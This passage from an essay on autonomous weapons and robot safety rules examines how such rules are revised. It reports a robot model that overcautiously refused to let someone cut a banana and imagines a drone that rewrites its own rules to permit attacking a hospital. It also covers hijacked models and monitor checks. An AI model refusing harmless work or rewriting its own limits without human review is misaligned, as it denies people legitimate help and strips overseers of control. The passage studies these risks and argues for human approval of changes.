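Amending the generated set clearly helped. Over the first five rounds, its score rose from 79.1% to 86.7% in the normal condition and from 58.4% to 74.6% in the reversed one, so most of the gain came from the reversed condition. Before any amendment, the generated set did worse in the normal condition than no constitution.

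The Three Laws got worse in both conditions when the model amended them. Sermanet and colleagues think specific rules hold up better when the model's values are reversed, because a rule like "do not leave the fenced area" can be applied without any idea of goodness. "Minimise harm" needs a lot of interpretation, which may be why amending the First Law hurt it. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the generated rules also became more general as the model amended them, yet improved. They also gained about 64,000 characters of detail, while the Three Laws gained about 700.

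Asimov's rules did better in a small side test. The researchers took seven dangerous commands that a hijacked model had given a self-driving robot, such as to ignore a stop sign, and had a second model check them against a constitution. Using a four-law version of Asimov's rules, the second model caught five of the seven commands, and after five rounds of amendment to the rules it caught all seven. However, it also caught all seven with the same careful prompt and no constitution. With a different constitution, made up of 12 generated rules, its score fell from seven to five after ten rounds of amendment. With only seven cases, a single answer changes the score by 14 percentage points, so the test can't show much either way.

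The highest-scoring constitution in the main experiment had 128 rules and went through ten rounds of amendment. It scored 84.3% but ran to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. At that length, it loses much of the readability that makes a fixed list attractive. A set of 32 rules with two rounds of amendment scored 82.3% with about 12,500 characters, which a lawyer could read in ten minutes. For a weapon, I think most people would accept two points less agreement in exchange for rules short enough to read in full.

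### Newer models

None of these questions was about whether to attack someone. People mostly agree that a robot shouldn't crush rubbish next to a child, so researchers can score a model against their answers. People agree much less about how many civilian deaths are excessive, and it is unclear whose answers would count as correct on that question.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. In one part, the models received a written limit, such as a robot's maximum load of 10 kg for one arm and 20 kg for two, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could lift. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, although the best of them identified the likely injury in a written scenario more than 90% of the time.

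The rule "I cannot lift objects over 20 kg" is clear. The models presumably failed because they couldn't judge the objects from a picture, and rewording the rule would do little to fix that. Jindal and colleagues got better results by training models to reason about a robot's limits before answering, which changes how the models apply the rule but not the rule itself.

Google has continued in this direction. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, in which the model reasons about danger and simpler systems prevent collisions. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, Google added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* objects that passing such a test doesn't establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

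In the most recent study, *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), current models such as GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms in household tasks, with and without a written policy of 13 safety rules and a set of automatic checks. The rules and checks together reduced harm for every model, though some models still broke the policy at times. *LEASH* didn't test the rules without the checks, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed. It also gave every model the same policy, so the 2025 experiment is still better evidence on whether amending rules helps.

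### Reasons to revise

The strongest reason to revise a rule is that it is wrong. In a live demonstration, DeepMind's model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items. Another generated rule required robots to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. Anyone could fix these by deleting or rewording a line. An error in a weapon's rules is much more serious, since every copy of the weapon will repeat it. After the British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying enemy missiles were too broad, leaving them unchanged would have been hard to defend.

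The law can also change. If states agreed to ban autonomous attacks on people, their armies would have to remove people from their autonomous weapons' lists of permitted targets by the day the treaty took effect. States can also drop restrictions, as five countries did when they left the Mine Ban Treaty.

Missions change far more often than treaties. A drone needs new coordinates for almost every flight, and hardly anyone thinks its permitted zone should stay the same for twenty years.

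The right rules also depend on where a robot is used. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person is near, while a hospital needs robots that work beside patients. Even the rule about door handles might suit a clinic that wants a supervisor present at all times. The researchers therefore don't recommend a universal constitution and expect people to edit the rules for each setting. A weapon that hunts radars may likewise need different rules at sea and in a city.

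Someone who wants permanently fixed rules could reply that an army should scrap a faulty weapon and build another. That still revises the rules, but more slowly and at greater expense. The advantage is that the army would have to test the new weapon from the beginning, whereas it is tempting to leave a one-line edit untested because it seems so small.

### Reasons to leave the rules alone

A rule that changes often is harder to rely on. Suppose an army updates the no-fire list for its 40 drones on Monday, but three drones are out of contact and still have last week's list. Their commander may believe that a newly opened clinic is protected when it isn't on those three drones' list. Soldiers who work near the drones also have to know which version each drone is using.

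Hurried revisions can cause another accident. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, commanders introduced a standby procedure. According to Hawley, it contributed to the death of an American pilot only days later. The people using the procedure apparently hadn't worked out how it would interact with automatic mode.

Pressure to loosen a limit is likely to be greatest when the limit matters most. An army has little reason to relax its protection of hospitals in peacetime. The American military relaxed its limits on civilian deaths during the war against Islamic State, and the reported Israeli order on civilian risk dates from the first day of the Gaza war. Pressure can also lead to tighter rules, as when the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire after they had killed friendly airmen. But an army can hardly overlook the deaths of friendly airmen, while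 it may never learn about a family its drone killed behind enemy lines.

An army can also loosen a rule in steps that each look reasonable. It might begin with "never fire at a hospital" and add "unless someone is firing from it". After an ambush it might change this to "unless someone has fired from it today", and later to "this week". The officers who approve the last version may compare it only with the previous one, which differs by only a few days, and forget the original rule.

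If authorised people can change the rules, an intruder may find a way to change them too. Sermanet and colleagues suggest computing a hash of the approved constitution and regularly comparing it with the official version on a trusted server. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the text, so this would catch most secret edits while the robot is connected. A drone out of contact would need a protected copy of the hash on board. A hash also can't detect a bad rule that authorised people approved, and it doesn't protect the cameras or the model that reads the rules.

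Revising the rules can invalidate earlier legal reviews and earlier proofs that the software obeys them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use, but it doesn't specify how much an army may change an old weapon before it counts as new. France listed reviews after modification among the subjects the Geneva experts still have to settle. Similarly, a proof covers only the rules that the engineers checked.

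### Tightening and loosening

An army wouldn't have to repeat all of this work after every change. For example, suppose the army changes the monitor that blocks any shot within 500 metres of a hospital. If it raises the distance to 700 metres, the monitor permits only shots that it would have permitted before, so a finding that the weapon never fires within 500 metres still holds. If it lowers the distance to 300 metres, the finding no longer holds, and somebody has to do a new review.

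Let *P* be the set of attacks the old rules permit and *P*′ the set the new rules permit. A revision tightens the rules if every attack in *P*′ is also in *P*. Anything reviewers have established about every attack in *P* then also applies to every attack in *P*′. Adding a prohibition to Arkin's governor tightens the rules. Deleting a prohibition, adding an obligation to fire, or adding an exception that begins with "unless" may permit new attacks.

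Tightening a rule preserves guarantees about what a weapon will not do, but it can easily break a guarantee that the weapon will act. For example, a ship's gun that is barred from firing towards a shipping lane may fail to stop a missile from that direction. For a drone that hunts targets, though, it seems sensible to make rules quick to tighten and slow to loosen.

### The machine as its own editor

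Like the Zeroth Law, which Asimov's robots gave themselves, DeepMind's amendment to the First Law allows a robot to injure one person for a greater good.

A drone that could amend its rules by the DeepMind method during a mission might start with "never attack a hospital". It might then generate a scenario in which someone on a hospital roof is about to fire a rocket into a crowd, and add an exception for attacks that save more lives than they take. The laws of war already contain a much narrower exception. A hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy, and the attacker must normally give a warning first. The drone's exception, which no lawyer would have reviewed, would cover far more cases, including some in which the patients and staff had done nothing to endanger anyone.

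An enemy could also influence what such a drone learned. A few soldiers might fake surrenders until the drone stopped treating raised hands as a sign of surrender, and it might then attack someone who really was surrendering. The testing problem that Lundgren and Wood raise about weapons that keep learning would also apply to this drone.

The best argument for letting the machine revise its own rules is that it could respond to an enemy's trick at once. But the drones could report the trick, and people could revise the rule overnight. Sermanet and colleagues use the model to propose amendments and leave the final decision to humans. This seems a good division of labour, since a model can generate thousands of awkward cases that a team of lawyers would never have time to think of.

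### The operator

An operator often knows things that the people who wrote the rules didn't. If he learns that families have moved back into a village, he should be able to add it to the no-fire list without waiting for approval. The worst likely result is that the drone doesn't strike a lawful target.

Letting an operator remove a restriction alone is much riskier. He may be under fire, or angry about a friend who died that morning, and anger was associated with mistreatment of civilians in the American survey of 2006. Software that gives one person this power loses much of the advantage that Arkin claims for robots over soldiers. The checkpoint system run by a language model, by contrast, lets no operator override its rules. That protects civilians from a reckless operator, but it could also leave soldiers with no remedy if a rule is mistaken.

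### Two keys

Arkin's two-key rule covers changes to the coded laws of war but not to the rules of engagement. This makes sense because mission orders have to change often, and a careless order can't make the governor permit anything the laws of war forbid as long as those prohibitions stay active.

Requiring two keys protects the rules from one person's mistake or malice, but only if the second person is willing to refuse. If the second key belonged to an officer like General Austin, who by Gersten's account always deferred to him, it would add little except delay. A better holder would be someone outside the commander's chain of command, such as a legal officer whose career doesn't depend on the mission. Even then, the two key holders can only correct the software's version of the law. If they agree to delete the protection of hospitals, the governor will accept the change, but attacking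 hospitals will still be illegal.

An override also takes two people in Arkin's design, but it is meant as an exception for a particular attack. Each rule in his prototype has a field that marks it as active or inactive, and the design allows an operator's override to be recorded there. The software ignores inactive rules, so the exception lasts for the rest of the mission unless somebody switches the rule back on. An override should probably expire by itself after one attack. The messages that military lawyers receive about overrides would also be useful for finding problems. If operators override the same rule 30 times in a month, either the rule or the operators' use of overrides needs correcting.

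Even with the two-key lock, people can loosen a weapon's behaviour without changing the locked rules. They can lower the certainty threshold, give a target a higher military necessity, or retrain the software that recognises combatants. A commander who lowers the required certainty from 95% to 60% leaves the laws of war unchanged, but the drone may then fire at people it would previously have spared. An army that wants two people to approve any loosening of the rules would have to apply the lock to these changes too.
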